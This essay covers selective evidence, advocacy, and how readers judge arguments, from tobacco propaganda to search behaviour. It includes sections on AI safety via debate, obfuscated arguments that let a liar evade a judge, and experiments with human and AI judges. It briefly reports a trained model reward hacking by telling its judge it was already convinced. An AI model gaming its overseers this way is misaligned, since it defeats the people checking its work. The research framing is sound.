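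One commenter asked why the listener couldn't be mistaken about what the theorems are. She might think it only 1% likely that he will assert some theorem he hasn't yet mentioned. Demski replied that Bayesian probability doesn't allow this. If she is more than 50% sure of a hypothesis, and it implies that he will assert the theorem, she must be more than 50% sure that he will, even if no one has worked out the implication.

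The commenter then suggested that the problem comes from requiring the reasoner to reason now about everything an endless process will ever produce, and has little to do with honesty or filtering. Demski largely accepted this, and said that, as research, the result would be better presented as a limit on how a reasoner can learn about logic and mathematics. He still thought it caused problems for the standard Bayesian treatment of filtered evidence. The concession matters for the reader by the river because she doesn't need beliefs about all of arithmetic. She is comparing a few plausible rules that a lawyer might follow, and her difficulty is that she doesn't know which one he used.

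Yudkowsky warns that a reader who ignores every argument from an interested party can dismiss whatever she dislikes. If she knows the subject well and has heard her own side's best arguments, an opponent's selectivity gives her no reason to suppose that her side has other good arguments she hasn't heard, so the opponent's facts still count. She should be much warier when the subject is new to her and she has heard only one side.

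### Genuine studies, selectively shared

In January 1954, American tobacco companies announced a research committee in newspaper advertisements across the country. The committee sent doctors a newsletter that featured real studies by independent scientists when those studies cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer. It did not need to falsify anything, because any large body of research on a real effect contains some studies that fail to detect it.

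James Weatherall, Cailin O'Connor and Justin Bruner modelled this strategy in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*. In their model, scientists run experiments to find out which of two actions is better and share their results. Policymakers run no experiments but learn from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who passes on only the studies that happen to favour the worse action. The scientists can all arrive at the truth while the policymakers become confident that the worse action is better.

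Suppose smoking is harmful, and each patient's outcome in a study has a 55% chance of pointing to harm. If smoking were harmless, the chance would be 45%. Scientists study 1,000 patients in all, which should give about 29 bits of evidence for harm. The propagandist shares only the studies in which fewer than half the patients' outcomes point to harm.

| Division of the 1,000 patients | Expected number of misleading studies | Evidence for "harmless" in those studies |
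|---|---|---|
| 100 studies of 10 | 26 | 23 bits |
| 10 studies of 100 | 1.3 | 2.4 bits |
| 1 study of 1,000 | 0.0007 | almost none |

A policymaker who saw only the 26 small studies, and took them for a fair sample, would put the odds at millions to one that smoking is harmless. If she also heard from scientists directly, but counted the propagandist's copies as new studies, she would have to hear about roughly four fifths of all the research before it outweighed his copies. Large studies give the propagandist far less material. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner likewise found that small studies help the propagandist, and that policymakers do better when they hear from more of the scientists themselves. A company that pays for its own research and publishes only what suits it benefits more from many small studies than from a few large ones.

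A policymaker who realises that an industry newsletter is not a fair sample can correct for this if she knows how many studies were run and that the newsletter reported every one that favoured the industry. Out of a hundred small studies, for example, about 26 should favour the industry if smoking is harmful and about 50 if it is harmless, so she could learn the truth by counting the reported studies. But in the 1950s nobody was keeping a list of studies, so she would not have known the total.

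Selection can also happen before there are any results to share. In a model by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner, scientists honestly use different methods, some of which make a harmful product look good. A company funds the scientists whose methods already favour its product, which lets them run more experiments and publish more. Younger scientists then copy the methods of those who seem most successful. The field can drift toward the wrong answer even though nobody changes or hides a result. Holman and Bruner's example is a group of drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after heart attacks. Studies of heart rhythm favoured the drugs, and doctors prescribed them widely. In a large trial that measured deaths, patients on some of these drugs died more often than patients on a placebo.

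Selection can mislead even when no company is involved. In *A chain as strong as its strongest link?*, Gelman (2023) notes that published estimates of how well policies work are often too high by a factor of two or more, because researchers and journals favour positive and statistically significant results. Suppose a policy's true effect is the same size as the typical random error in a study of it, and journals publish only estimates at least twice that size. The published estimates will then average about two and a half times the true effect. Gelman describes a cycle in which such estimates create unrealistic hopes and the next round of policies disappoints.

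### Rules that change the filter

Laws and journals can make a source less selective, which a reader usually can't do herself. Trial registration requires researchers to announce a medical trial, and the outcome they plan to measure, before they have any results. A reader can then look up how many trials there were, which is the kind of number the coin advocate withheld. Registration also restores a condition of the unraveling argument, because she can see that a trial has finished without its results being reported, and can take the company's silence as a sign that they were unfavorable.

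Registration deals with only some kinds of selection. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) models a researcher who can manipulate a randomised trial by choosing subjects who will respond well, giving the treatment to patients who were healthier to begin with, or reporting only some outcomes. A public list of planned outcomes makes selective reporting easier to catch, but it won't reveal that the subjects were unusual. It also wouldn't have helped with the heartbeat drugs if every trial had registered the wrong outcome.

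Governments often make disclosure compulsory. In the urn experiment, requiring senders to show exactly K balls would have done little when N was much larger than K, since senders already showed about K. For the case where K and N were both 1, Farina and colleagues simulated the rule and found that it raised the correlation between truth and estimate from 0.32 to at most 0.34. The rule stops some senders from hiding bad evidence, but it also forces scrupulous senders to show misleading evidence they would otherwise have withheld.

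They discuss several alternatives. A recruiter could ask every applicant for two references instead of one. This raises K, which in their theory always helps the receiver, provided she has time to read them. The recruiter could also specify which jobs applicants must describe, so that they can't choose. This reduces N, which may help or harm, as the case of three balls from ten showed. Regulators can require a summary in a fixed form, like a nutrition label, but a summary loses detail, and somebody has to check that it is accurate.

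Accounting standards work partly by limiting how many ways a company can present its key figures. Investors can also sue if a press release contains questionable claims that later cost them money, so press releases are fairly reliable. Companies have responded by encouraging other people to make vaguer claims for them. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, admirers repeatedly named it the most innovative corporation in America. The praise was mostly literally true, but it drew attention away from the risks Enron was taking, and nobody could easily have sued over it.

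Courts go further and keep some evidence from the jury. This can help despite Good's theorem that free evidence never has negative expected value, because the theorem assumes that the reasoner has the right likelihood ratios. A juror who hears a fact only because a lawyer expected it to mislead her, and who can't estimate the effect of that selection, may well do better without it, though she also loses whatever she could have learned from it.

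## Whether argument favours the truth

Courts keep some evidence from the jury, but they also let each side answer the other. Suppose a town and a company are in court over water pollution. If the town's lawyer shows a juror three water samples out of ten, the company's lawyer can show her the other seven. The lawyers will also argue about what the samples mean, which is hard for her to judge because she isn't a chemist. If a skilled advocate could convince her of either conclusion, it is unclear why she should treat being convinced as evidence that the conclusion is true.

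### When being convinced is no evidence

*Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex, argues that on some subjects a reasoner shouldn't trust an argument just because it convinces her. When he was young, Alexander read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history and thought Venus had been a comet. Velikovsky convinced him completely, then the rebuttals did, then the replies to the rebuttals, and so on for several rounds. He stopped going back and forth when he read other eccentric historians, who traced Noah's Flood to the fall of Atlantis, a meteor strike or a lost Ice Age civilisation. Each theory seemed practically proven, but they couldn't all be right, so he concluded that he was gullible about ancient history.

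Alexander's premise is that in such a field, a false argument convinces a non-expert as easily as a true one. She is then equally likely to be convinced whether the conclusion is true or false, so her being convinced has a likelihood ratio of 1 and provides no evidence. She should therefore keep the probability she started with, even if she can't answer the argument. Alexander keeps the archaeology professors' view.

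The rest of the argument follows from the premise by Bayes' rule, so any dispute must be about the premise. Suppose an advocate could convince the reader 90% of the time if his claim were true and 80% of the time if it were false. Being convinced gives her only 0.17 bits of evidence for the claim. But if he fails to convince her, the likelihood ratio is 10/20, which is one bit of evidence against it. A gullible reader can therefore learn a fair amount from arguments that fail to convince her. She learns nothing from either result only if she is equally likely to be convinced of true and false claims.

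Reading rival eccentrics is a good way to measure that rate. If five books give incompatible explanations of the Flood and all five convince her, she has accepted at least four false arguments. She could run the same test on three books, one blaming the factory, one a farm and one an old mine, provided only one of these killed the fish.

Alexander himself follows the advice only on subjects he knows little about and where deceptive arguments are notorious, but he thinks most people should apply it more widely. Following it replaces the problem of judging arguments with the problem of choosing whom to trust, and prestige can be a poor guide. A law student who commented on the essay had studied compulsory sterilisation in America and found that nearly everyone involved had offered convincing legal and scientific arguments for it. When the Supreme Court upheld the practice in *Buck v. Bell*,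 only one justice dissented, and he gave no reasons. Alexander accepts that people who still take strange arguments seriously may be the only ones who can notice when a basic belief is wrong.

*Why You Should Never Update Your Beliefs* is an ironic extension of the essay, and its author disowns the title. It adds that many arguments reach a reader because they have already persuaded other people. Suppose one in five arguments for a false claim would convince her, and three in five for a true claim. Being convinced by an argument picked at random then triples the odds that its claim is true. If she hears only the most convincing of ten arguments for each claim, a false claim will convince her 89% of the time and a true one almost always, so being convinced raises the odds by only 12%.

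The same piece summarises the philosopher Michael Huemer's case for deferring to experts. Someone who weighs the arguments herself will either agree with most of the experts, in which case she has wasted her time, or disagree, in which case she is probably wrong. This assumes that the experts are unbiased and that most of them agree. The reader by the river has no majority to defer to, because the two retired chemists contradict each other.

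### Rejecting an argument without finding its flaw

Someone who sees a clever proof that 1 equals 0 doesn't doubt arithmetic while she looks for the mistake. Jeremy Fantl, in *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, argues that people can often treat arguments about politics, religion and science the same way. He calls an argument *apparently flawless* to a person who has spent significant time on it, finds each step compelling and can't expose a flaw. He thinks apparent flawlessness is usually rather weak evidence that the argument is right. It is weakest when the person would probably have missed any flaw, for instance because the argument uses statistical methods she never learned. An amateur may therefore be able to keep a belief that an expert, faced with the same argument, would have to give up.

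In one of Fantl's examples, a person who denies that psychic powers exist reads statistical summaries of many experiments that seem to prove they do. She can still know that the powers don't exist, as long as her belief rests on grounds she is competent to assess.

Bayes' rule supports much of this. Suppose a counterargument would seem flawless to her 90% of the time if its conclusion were true and 60% of the time if it were false. Failing to find a flaw then divides the odds for her own belief by 1.5. If she was 99% confident, she should drop only to 98.5%. But ten independent counterarguments of this kind would take her to 63%, and if she had started at 60%, a single one would take her to 50%. Fantl's argument protects firm beliefs that rest on good evidence, and the reader by the river doesn't yet have such a belief about the factory.

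Fantl goes further and says that a person who knows an argument is misleading shouldn't engage with it open-mindedly, meaning that she shouldn't be willing to lower her confidence if she can't find the flaw. But people who are wrong usually think they know too, so a follower of Velikovsky could use the same rule to dismiss the astronomers. Fantl also requires the person to be competent to assess her own grounds, which helps, though people also misjudge their competence.

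John Stuart Mill held that people may rely on an opinion only because others have had every chance to refute it. Amateurs could follow Fantl's advice and still meet Mill's condition, provided somebody competent still listens to the other side. Fantl also says that authors should set out their opponents' case in full. This teaches readers the skills they need to judge the author's own argument, which makes that argument harder for them to dismiss.

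### Trusting the people who heard the arguments out

A reader who can't judge the arguments might ask people who have studied them. Philip Trammell has described how this can mislead her, even if everyone is sincere. People who find the first argument for an unusual claim unconvincing tend to lose interest, while those who find it convincing go on to the next one. After several arguments, nearly everyone who knows them well believes the claim, because the people who weren't convinced have stopped studying it.

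Suppose the case for a false claim has twenty steps, each of which 90% of listeners accept. Of a thousand listeners, about 122 accept every step and believe the claim. The other 878 drop out at different steps. A believer who looks at any one of them sees someone who rejected a step that nine in ten listeners accept. He will therefore feel very secure, even though most of the audience rejected the argument.

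The reader should therefore count everyone who started, not only those who finished. Even then, she can't be sure what the count means. If the subject is very difficult, the 122 may be the only people able to follow a correct argument. But someone who wants to protect a weak case can begin with an argument so implausible that likely critics leave before examining the rest.

### Whether a small advantage adds up

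Alexander is more hopeful in a later essay, *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (Slate Star Codex). He calls logical debate an "asymmetric weapon", meaning it works better for people who are right. Violence, rhetoric and moving documentaries work equally well for either side, so anyone who wins with them wins by luck. In debate, at least under ideal conditions, the side that is right can produce stronger evidence. This advantage may be tiny, and any one debate may change nobody's mind, but he expects the effects to accumulate.

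The conditions are demanding. Two people who disagree must both want the conversation, respect each other, keep to an agreed subject and have no audience judging who wins. His best example is a dispute between scientists. Nyhan and Reifler had reported that correcting people's false beliefs could strengthen those beliefs, and Porter and Wood had found the opposite. Together the four designed a larger study, which found that corrections generally don't backfire.

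Suppose the true side wins 60% of debates. Whether the advantage accumulates depends on what produces the 60%.

| How the true side wins 60% of debates | Belief in the winning side after one debate | Highest belief after endless debates on one question |
|---|---|---|
| It has a 60% chance in every debate, independently | 60% | Approaches 100% |
| It wins 70% of debates on three quarters of questions, and 30% on the rest | 60% | 75% |
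| It wins every debate on 60% of questions, and none on the rest | 60% | 60% |

In the first row, about 57 debates are enough on average to reach odds of 99 to 1. In the third row, one persuasive error decides every debate on some questions, so the reader learns no more from a hundred debates than from one. She can't tell from the results whether her question is one of these. Alexander compares truth-seekers to people taking readings in a hurricane, whose errors cancel if a thousand of them average their results, but this works only if the wind doesn't push everyone's readings in the same direction.

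A liar also needs less time than his opponent. The writer Tim Harford, whose article Alexander discusses, points out that people can easily invent engaging claims, while a refutation may need a fiddly set of facts. Suppose a false claim takes one minute to state and ten to refute, and each side has an hour. The liar makes sixty claims, and his opponent refutes six. A judge who counts unanswered claims will be impressed by the other 54. If she instead picks six at random and the opponent refutes them all, she has good reason to think most of the rest are false too, since this would happen less than one time in 64 if half of the sixty were true. She learns much less if the opponent chooses which six to answer.

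The reader also cannot expect the side with weaker arguments to give up. Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib in 2019, observed that an argument should lower her belief in its conclusion if it is weaker than she expected. If a clever friend who usually sends her arguments stops, she may suspect that he has run out. Each side therefore has a reason to keep talking, whether or not the other side does. Caplan suggests building a reputation for speaking only when one has something new to say, so that listeners don't take silence for defeat. Readers of his post replied that people also keep quiet because they might lose friends over an opinion. So the length of the argument about the river is poor evidence that either side still has anything good to add.

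### When rival advocates inform a naive judge

Competition between advocates works best on evidence that neither can forge. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when competition brings out everything relevant. A sophisticated judge who knows what evidence exists and what each party wants may not need it, because she can treat a party's silence as a sign that the missing evidence is unfavourable to that party. For a naive or poorly informed judge, competition isn't generally enough unless the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed or she is trying to advance the parties' own welfare.

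Opposed interests can help, as with the ten water samples. The town's lawyer leaves out seven of them, but the company's lawyer supplies those seven. The reader therefore reaches the probability of guilt that all ten support, about 3%, without knowing anything about either lawyer's motives.

This depends on both lawyers having access to the samples and room to show them. If each may show only three, she will see three against three and stay at 50%. Knowing how they chose won't help her, because each lawyer could very probably have found three favourable samples whether the factory was guilty or innocent. A year of reading books by rival advocates could leave her at 50% in the same way, if each has space for only his best few facts.

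The parties must also have opposing interests in the fact in question. Suppose a test shows that the river's fish are still unsafe to eat. The company would rather not pay for that and the town would rather not lose its fishing trade, so neither lawyer will mention the test.

### How a weak checker can catch a strong liar

She has more power if she can ask questions the advocate didn't expect. Suppose a chemist says he can smell the difference between water from above the factory and water from below it. She can't smell any difference. She tosses a coin in secret, hands him a jar from one place or the other, and asks where it came from. If the two waters smell the same, he will be right half the time, however clever he is. He has one chance in 1,024 of getting ten right in a row. If a chemist who could smell the difference would never make a mistake, each correct answer gives her one bit.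 (The test shows that the waters differ, not that the difference killed any fish.)

In an *interactive proof*, a checker with little computing power puts unpredictable questions to a stronger party who may be lying. An honest party defending a true claim can nearly always pass, and nobody can pass when defending a false one except by rare luck. In 1990, Adi Shamir proved that such a checker can verify any claim that a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory, even if settling it would take an astronomically long time. The method turns a claim into statements about polynomials. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and the higher-degree polynomials used in the proof also meet at only a few points. A liar who describes the wrong polynomial is therefore wrong about almost every point on it, so a question about a random point will usually expose him.

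The theory assumes that the checker makes no mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) puts a human in that role and states its guarantees in terms of how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. For the jars, the first rate is 50%. If the reader mixes up the jars 5% of the time, she shouldn't insist on a perfect score. With twenty jars and a pass mark of sixteen, a chemist who can smell the difference passes 99.7% of the time, and one who is guessing passes 0.6%.

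A second party can make checking much easier. Suppose the company logged the waste it released in each of about a million (2²⁰) minutes and says the total is 40 tonnes. The reader can look up the figure for any minute but can't add them all up. If the company puts one false figure into its calculation, a single random check has a one in a million chance of finding it.

Now suppose a rival who has also read the log says the total is 90 tonnes. She asks both of them for the total in each half of the period. Since they disagree about the whole, they must disagree about at least one half. She picks a half they disagree about, asks for the totals of its two halves, and repeats the process. After twenty rounds they disagree about a single minute, and she looks up that minute in the log. An honest party gives the right total every time, so the entry will match the figure from whichever of them was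 honest. The whole check requires her to do a few dozen small additions and read one entry.

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed using debate to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems argue for different answers, and a human decides which is right. The researchers showed that if both sides argue as well as possible, a judge with limited time can in principle settle very hard questions, because she only has to follow one line of the argument to its end. They hoped that in a debate it would be harder to lie than to refute a lie.

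### A flaw that neither side can find

The log is an easy case because the honest rival can work out which half contains the error. In other cases, the honest rival may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where. Mathematicians have quick tests that can show a large number isn't prime without revealing any of its factors. Suppose a liar says such a number is prime, and argues that it has no factor in the first half of the possible range and none in the second. His rival has run the test, so she knows that at least one of these statements is false. She can't tell which, and the liar may not know either.

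Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*. If it has a hundred steps, one of them false, and the opponent can challenge only one, she has a 1% chance of picking the false step. A judge who accepts every argument that survives its challenge will accept this one 99% of the time. If the judge instead rejects any argument that the opponent says contains a hidden flaw, true arguments with a hundred steps will lose as well. The opponent could show the judge the test for primes, but on many questions she may have no such shortcut, or the judge may be unable to follow it.

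Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a different form of debate in 2025 to reduce the problem. One debater breaks a claim into steps, and the second gives each step a probability, so the second can cast doubt on the whole claim without locating the error. If she gives each of a hundred independent steps 99%, the chance that all of them hold is only 37%, but at 99.9% per step it would be 90%. Because such small differences in her estimates change the result so much, the method's guarantees require arguments that don't depend on them.

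The judge can also fail when the honest side finds the flaw. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one.

### Experiments with human judges

The early experiments gave mixed results. In 2022, short debates didn't improve judges' accuracy on questions about long passages. A larger effort at New York University the next year did better. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about that work, describes how the researchers hired members of the university's debating team to argue about stories. The judges could read only the excerpts that the debaters quoted. Their accuracy was about 84%, about ten points higher than that of judges who questioned a single adviser, and the debates used about a third fewer words.

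A judge in this design could leave a debate at 50-50. The researchers told judges to choose a side only when they had a fully satisfactory reason to believe its answer, not just because it had argued better. They preferred unanswered questions to wrong answers. Even so, after months of practice, judges were confidently wrong on 6% or 7% of questions. According to the talk, the method fails if the simplest correct argument is too complex for any judge to follow.

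Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied judges who already had opinions. They recruited 34 people who accepted the mainstream scientific view of COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of it. The judges assessed factual claims about the disease, either after a three-round debate between two copies of the AI model GPT-4o or after talking to one copy that argued for a randomly chosen answer. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

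| Judges | Debate: accuracy before and after | Single adviser: accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2%, then 70.1% | 61.4%, then 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2%, then 71.1% | 63.4%, then 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0%, then 69.0% | 59.3%, then 64.3% |

Debate had a clear advantage among mainstream judges. Among sceptics, its advantage of 4.7 points could easily be due to chance. Debate also made mainstream judges less likely to abandon correct answers, which they did in 9% of debates, compared with 23% of sessions with a single adviser.

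The sessions with an adviser also provide a rough test of Alexander's premise. When the adviser disagreed with a judge, he changed the judge's answer 75% of the time if he was right and 51% of the time if he was wrong. Although the judges were gullible, being persuaded was therefore some evidence for the adviser's answer, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, or 0.56 bits. Not being persuaded was nearly one bit of evidence against it.

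In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment with 507 people and ten obscure scientific subjects, such as mirror life. They balanced the groups so that about half the participants began with a false general belief about the subject. Two copies of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then debated a specific question. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who talked to a single adviser.

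The improvement within the debate group is statistically significant, but the evidence for a difference between the groups is weaker. The percentages imply groups of about 90 and 80 people, and with groups that small, a final gap of nine points would arise by chance about one time in four. Judges who read a debate and then answered a different question about the same subject scored 58.4%, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from guessing.

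Independent votes helped more than discussion did. When Carro and colleagues combined judges' answers by vote, giving more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%, when people instead discussed the question in small groups after a debate.

The researchers also measured accuracy for confident verdicts alone, which has much the same effect as letting doubtful judges abstain. Accuracy rose from 61% for all judges who had read a debate on their question to 75% for those at least 85% confident, but only 28% of the judges were that confident.

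All these comparisons may make debate look better than it is, because the single adviser has to defend a false answer half the time, which an honest adviser would never do. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that judges agreed more often with stronger advisers of this kind, and so became less accurate.

### Experiments with AI judges

AI judges allow much larger experiments, though the results may not carry over to people. Rahman and colleagues found that models imitating particular human judges reached 78.5% accuracy after debates about COVID-19, compared with 69.8% for the same kind of model without a persona. They also tested claims about climate, using only AI judges.

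Carro and colleagues got much less encouraging results. Debate raised the accuracy of one AI judge, GPT-5.2, from 85% to 90%, but lowered that of the small model Gemma-3-4B from 72% to 48%. When the researchers instructed another model, Claude Sonnet 4, to hold a false general belief, it answered 13% of the questions correctly before the debate and 8% after.

Adding more copies of the same model didn't help, since copies tend to share their errors. When three copies discussed a debate, a judge who alone held the correct belief gave it up 26% of the time, while a judge who alone held the false belief switched to the correct one 18% of the time. With three different models, the two figures were roughly reversed.

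Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed the requirement to defend a false answer. One model solved a programming problem or logic puzzle and argued for its solution. A critic could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. They tested five pairings of stronger and weaker models and scored each judge on how well it recognised both correct and incorrect solutions. Adding a critic raised the score by 14 to 16 percentage points in three pairings and made no measurable difference in the other two.

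Where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. The critic might supply an input that made a program fail, which the judge could then work through. In the two pairings where debate made no difference, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to report what each side claimed without checking it. The researchers treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings. It fits the theory, in which the judge learns the truth about the log by looking up the disputed minute herself.

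In that experiment, the judge did as well after hearing one criticism as after hearing both sides respond. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found replies more useful when researchers trained models to win the judge's approval. Letting the first debater answer its critic made a weakened judge nearly as accurate as a normal judge who had heard no reply. A model trained without an opponent learned tricks, including writing that the judge was already convinced.

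## What happens when people study disputed questions

In the debate experiments, the judges read what the debaters gave them. Someone who studies a question on her own has to find the evidence, decide how much it has taught her, and work out who is lying. Psychologists and political scientists have tested how well people do these things, mostly with questions whose answers the researchers knew.

### Searching for the answer online

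*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments run in the United States between late 2019 and late 2021. Participants read the most popular new articles from mainstream and low-quality news sites and judged whether each article's central claim was true. In most of the studies, they saw the articles within three days of publication. Professional fact-checkers also rated the articles, and their most common rating counted as the right answer. The researchers encouraged some participants to search online before answering.

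| Study | Comparison | Judgements of false articles | Change in belief in false articles | Change in belief in true articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searchers and a separate group | 2,275 | +5.7 points | +7.2 points |
| 2 | The same people before and after searching | 2,020 | +7.1 points | +2.1 points |
| 3 | As study 2, with the same articles months later | 1,964 | +6.6 points | +4.7 points |
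| 4 | As study 2, with articles about COVID-19 | 772 | +6.7 points | +3.0 points |
| 5 | Searchers and a separate group, with searches recorded | 1,485 | +10.7 points | +15 points |

Searching made people more likely to believe false articles in all five studies. In study 2, 17.6% of the people who had correctly rated an article false or misleading changed their answer to "true" after searching. Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed an article changed their answer to "false".

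Searching also raised belief in true articles, although the increases in studies 2 and 4 could be due to chance. In study 1, it raised belief in false articles from about 30% to 36%. Suppose it raised belief in true ones from 65% to 72%. A verdict of "true" would then have had a likelihood ratio of about 2.2 before searching and 2.0 after, while any other verdict would have gone from 2 to 1 against the article to 2.3 to 1 against. On those figures, searching made people easier to convince without making them much better or worse at telling true articles from false ones. The results of studies 2 to 4 are more worrying, because there belief rose more for false articles than for true ones. (People already believed most of the true articles from mainstream sites, so that belief had less room to rise.)

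In study 5, participants installed a browser extension that recorded their Google results. Among people checking a false article, 38% saw at least one link to an unreliable news site, compared with 15% of those checking a true one. Aslett and colleagues attribute this to *data voids*, topics or phrases about which a search engine finds little except poor sources. One false article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Of the searches that used the phrase "engineered famine", 63% returned an unreliable site, while none of those that used "famine" without "engineered" did. Searches that repeated a false article's headline or web address returned an unreliable site 77% of the time, compared with 21% for other searches. Low-quality sites also often reuse each other's stories, so five search results may all repeat the same report.

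People who saw more unreliable sites were more likely to believe the false article than people who hadn't searched. This doesn't prove that the sites persuaded them, because people who got poor results also tended to score lower on digital literacy and may have differed in other ways. People whose results came only from very reliable sites were neither more nor less likely to believe the article than people who hadn't searched. Their belief may not have fallen because reliable sites often don't cover an invented story, and a searcher may not notice the omission.

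The paper has other weaknesses. The fact-checkers often disagreed about which articles were false. When Aslett and colleagues kept only the articles whose rating would have stayed the same if one fact-checker had changed their mind, the effect was in the same direction but was no longer statistically significant in two of four studies. The researchers also chose the articles and told people to search. People in the comparison groups who searched without encouragement were also more likely to believe false articles, but they may have searched because they already found the story plausible.

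In *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (2025), Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues reanalysed 765 searches from study 5 and concluded that how people searched mattered more than whether they searched. Those who recognised the false articles made more searches on average (1.8 against 1.5), got results from better sites, and used fewer words from the headline in their searches. But people who already doubt an article may be less likely to search using its words, so doubt could have caused the better searches.

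The same researchers then asked 200 people to check one of four new misleading articles. Some saw a tip beside the search results, such as "use your own words" or "read all the results before searching again". The tips made no significant difference to the quality of the results. In the group told to read everything, 78% recognised the article as misleading, compared with 60% of those who saw no tip, but the groups had only about 40 people each and the researchers hadn't planned to test that difference. Everyone in this experiment searched, so it didn't test the original finding that searching does harm.

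People's existing beliefs also shape what they search for. The reader by the river would find different pages if she searched for "factory poisoned fish" than if she searched for "factory cleared of fish deaths". *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports, from 21 studies with 9,906 participants, that people use narrow search terms that reflect their beliefs, and that the results then give them little reason to change their minds. In effect, they filter their own evidence without noticing. Prompting people to correct for this themselves had limited success. Changing the search engine or chatbot to return broader results worked better.

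Other experiments suggest that people have better judgement. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries, found that people rate true news as much more accurate than false news, and are slightly better at recognising false news as false than true news as true. In *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results*, only 2.6% of the people who saw inaccurate results near the top of a page clicked on them. The participants could compare these with accurate results on the same page, which someone in a data void cannot do. That may explain much of the difference from study 5.

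### More information, more confidence

In 1965, the psychologist Stuart Oskamp tested what happens as people read more about a single case. He gave 32 people, including eight clinical psychologists, a file about a real man in four instalments. The first contained little more than his age and occupation, and the others covered his childhood, his education, and his life after that. After each instalment, the readers answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about his personality and behaviour and stated how confident they were in each answer. Each question had five options, so someone guessing would be right 20% of the time.

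| Instalments read | Correct answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One | 26.0% | 33.2% |
| Two | 23.0% | 39.2% |
| Three | 28.4% | 46.0% |
| Four | 27.8% | 52.8% |

By the end of Oskamp's study, the average reader expected to have about 13 answers right but had only seven. A well-calibrated reader's accuracy should rise with confidence, but Oskamp's readers grew more confident while their accuracy hardly improved.

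Very hard tests make almost anyone look overconfident. *Probabilistic Mental Models* (Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting, 1991) discusses this "hard-easy effect", and Oskamp's test was very hard. The effect may explain some of the gap between confidence and accuracy, but it can't easily explain why the gap grew from 7 points to 25, because the questions stayed the same. Oskamp's study covers only 32 readers and one man's life, so it gives little idea of how often a longer file would help.

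*A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* (Miller, Spengler and Spengler, 2015) found a correlation of only about 0.15 between clinicians' confidence and their accuracy. This suggests that a clinician's confidence is only weak evidence that a diagnosis is right.

Beginners who get feedback show a different pattern. Sanchez and Dunning (2018), in *Overconfidence among beginners*, asked people to diagnose invented "zombie diseases" from symptoms that were useful but imperfect guides. According to Annie Duke's *BAD NEWS IN THE EVENT OF A ZOMBIE APOCALYPSE*, participants were slightly underconfident at first, rating their accuracy at 50% when it was 55%. After a few cases, their confidence rose well above their accuracy. Sanchez and Dunning traced this "beginner's bubble" to error-filled theories that participants had formed from a handful of patients.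 Participants corrected some of those errors as they saw more cases. Their accuracy then improved slowly, while their confidence stayed level for a time and then rose again.

Two further studies found a similar pattern in surveys of what people know about personal finance. Knowledge rose slowly with age, while confidence jumped in early adulthood. These surveys compared people of different ages instead of following the same people as they aged, so differences between generations could explain some of the pattern.

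The zombie doctors learned after each case whether they had been right, but the reader by the river gets no such feedback. If she forms a theory about the factory from her first three books, she won't learn from the others whether it is true, and she may interpret them in light of it. So her confidence could rise as the doctors' did, without the feedback that slowed theirs. It could also swing too far in both directions, as the volunteer forecasters' beliefs did.

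### "Do your own research"

The slogan "do your own research" tells people to ignore experts' conclusions and examine the evidence for themselves. In *Do Your Own Research*, Ballantyne, Celniker and Dunning (2022) report that the earliest use they could find came from Bill Cooper, an American conspiracy theorist who believed that aliens had invaded with the help of a secret world government. He told his audience to "read everything, believe nothing until you can prove it with your own research". By contrast, Immanuel Velikovsky, whose theory about Venus once convinced Scott Alexander, discouraged his followers from doing research and expected them to defer to him.

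Ballantyne and colleagues ask when such research is competent, using the example of someone who looks at a wet window to find out whether it is raining. If her neighbour's sprinkler often sprays the window, her method will often mislead her, even if she has never heard of the sprinkler. If she knows about the sprinkler and still looks only at the window, she is also being irresponsible. Competent research must lead to the right answer often enough, and the researcher must not ignore a problem she is in a position to see.

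Experts acquire this competence through courses, supervised practice and correction by others, which Ballantyne and colleagues call "scaffolding". Amateurs without it can study for decades and only become more attached to a mistake. In the nineteenth century, Pierre Wantzel proved that no general method can divide an angle into three equal parts with only a compass and an unmarked straightedge. Amateurs who can't follow the proof or won't accept it have kept proposing methods ever since, and some have spent years trying to persuade mathematicians that Wantzel was wrong.

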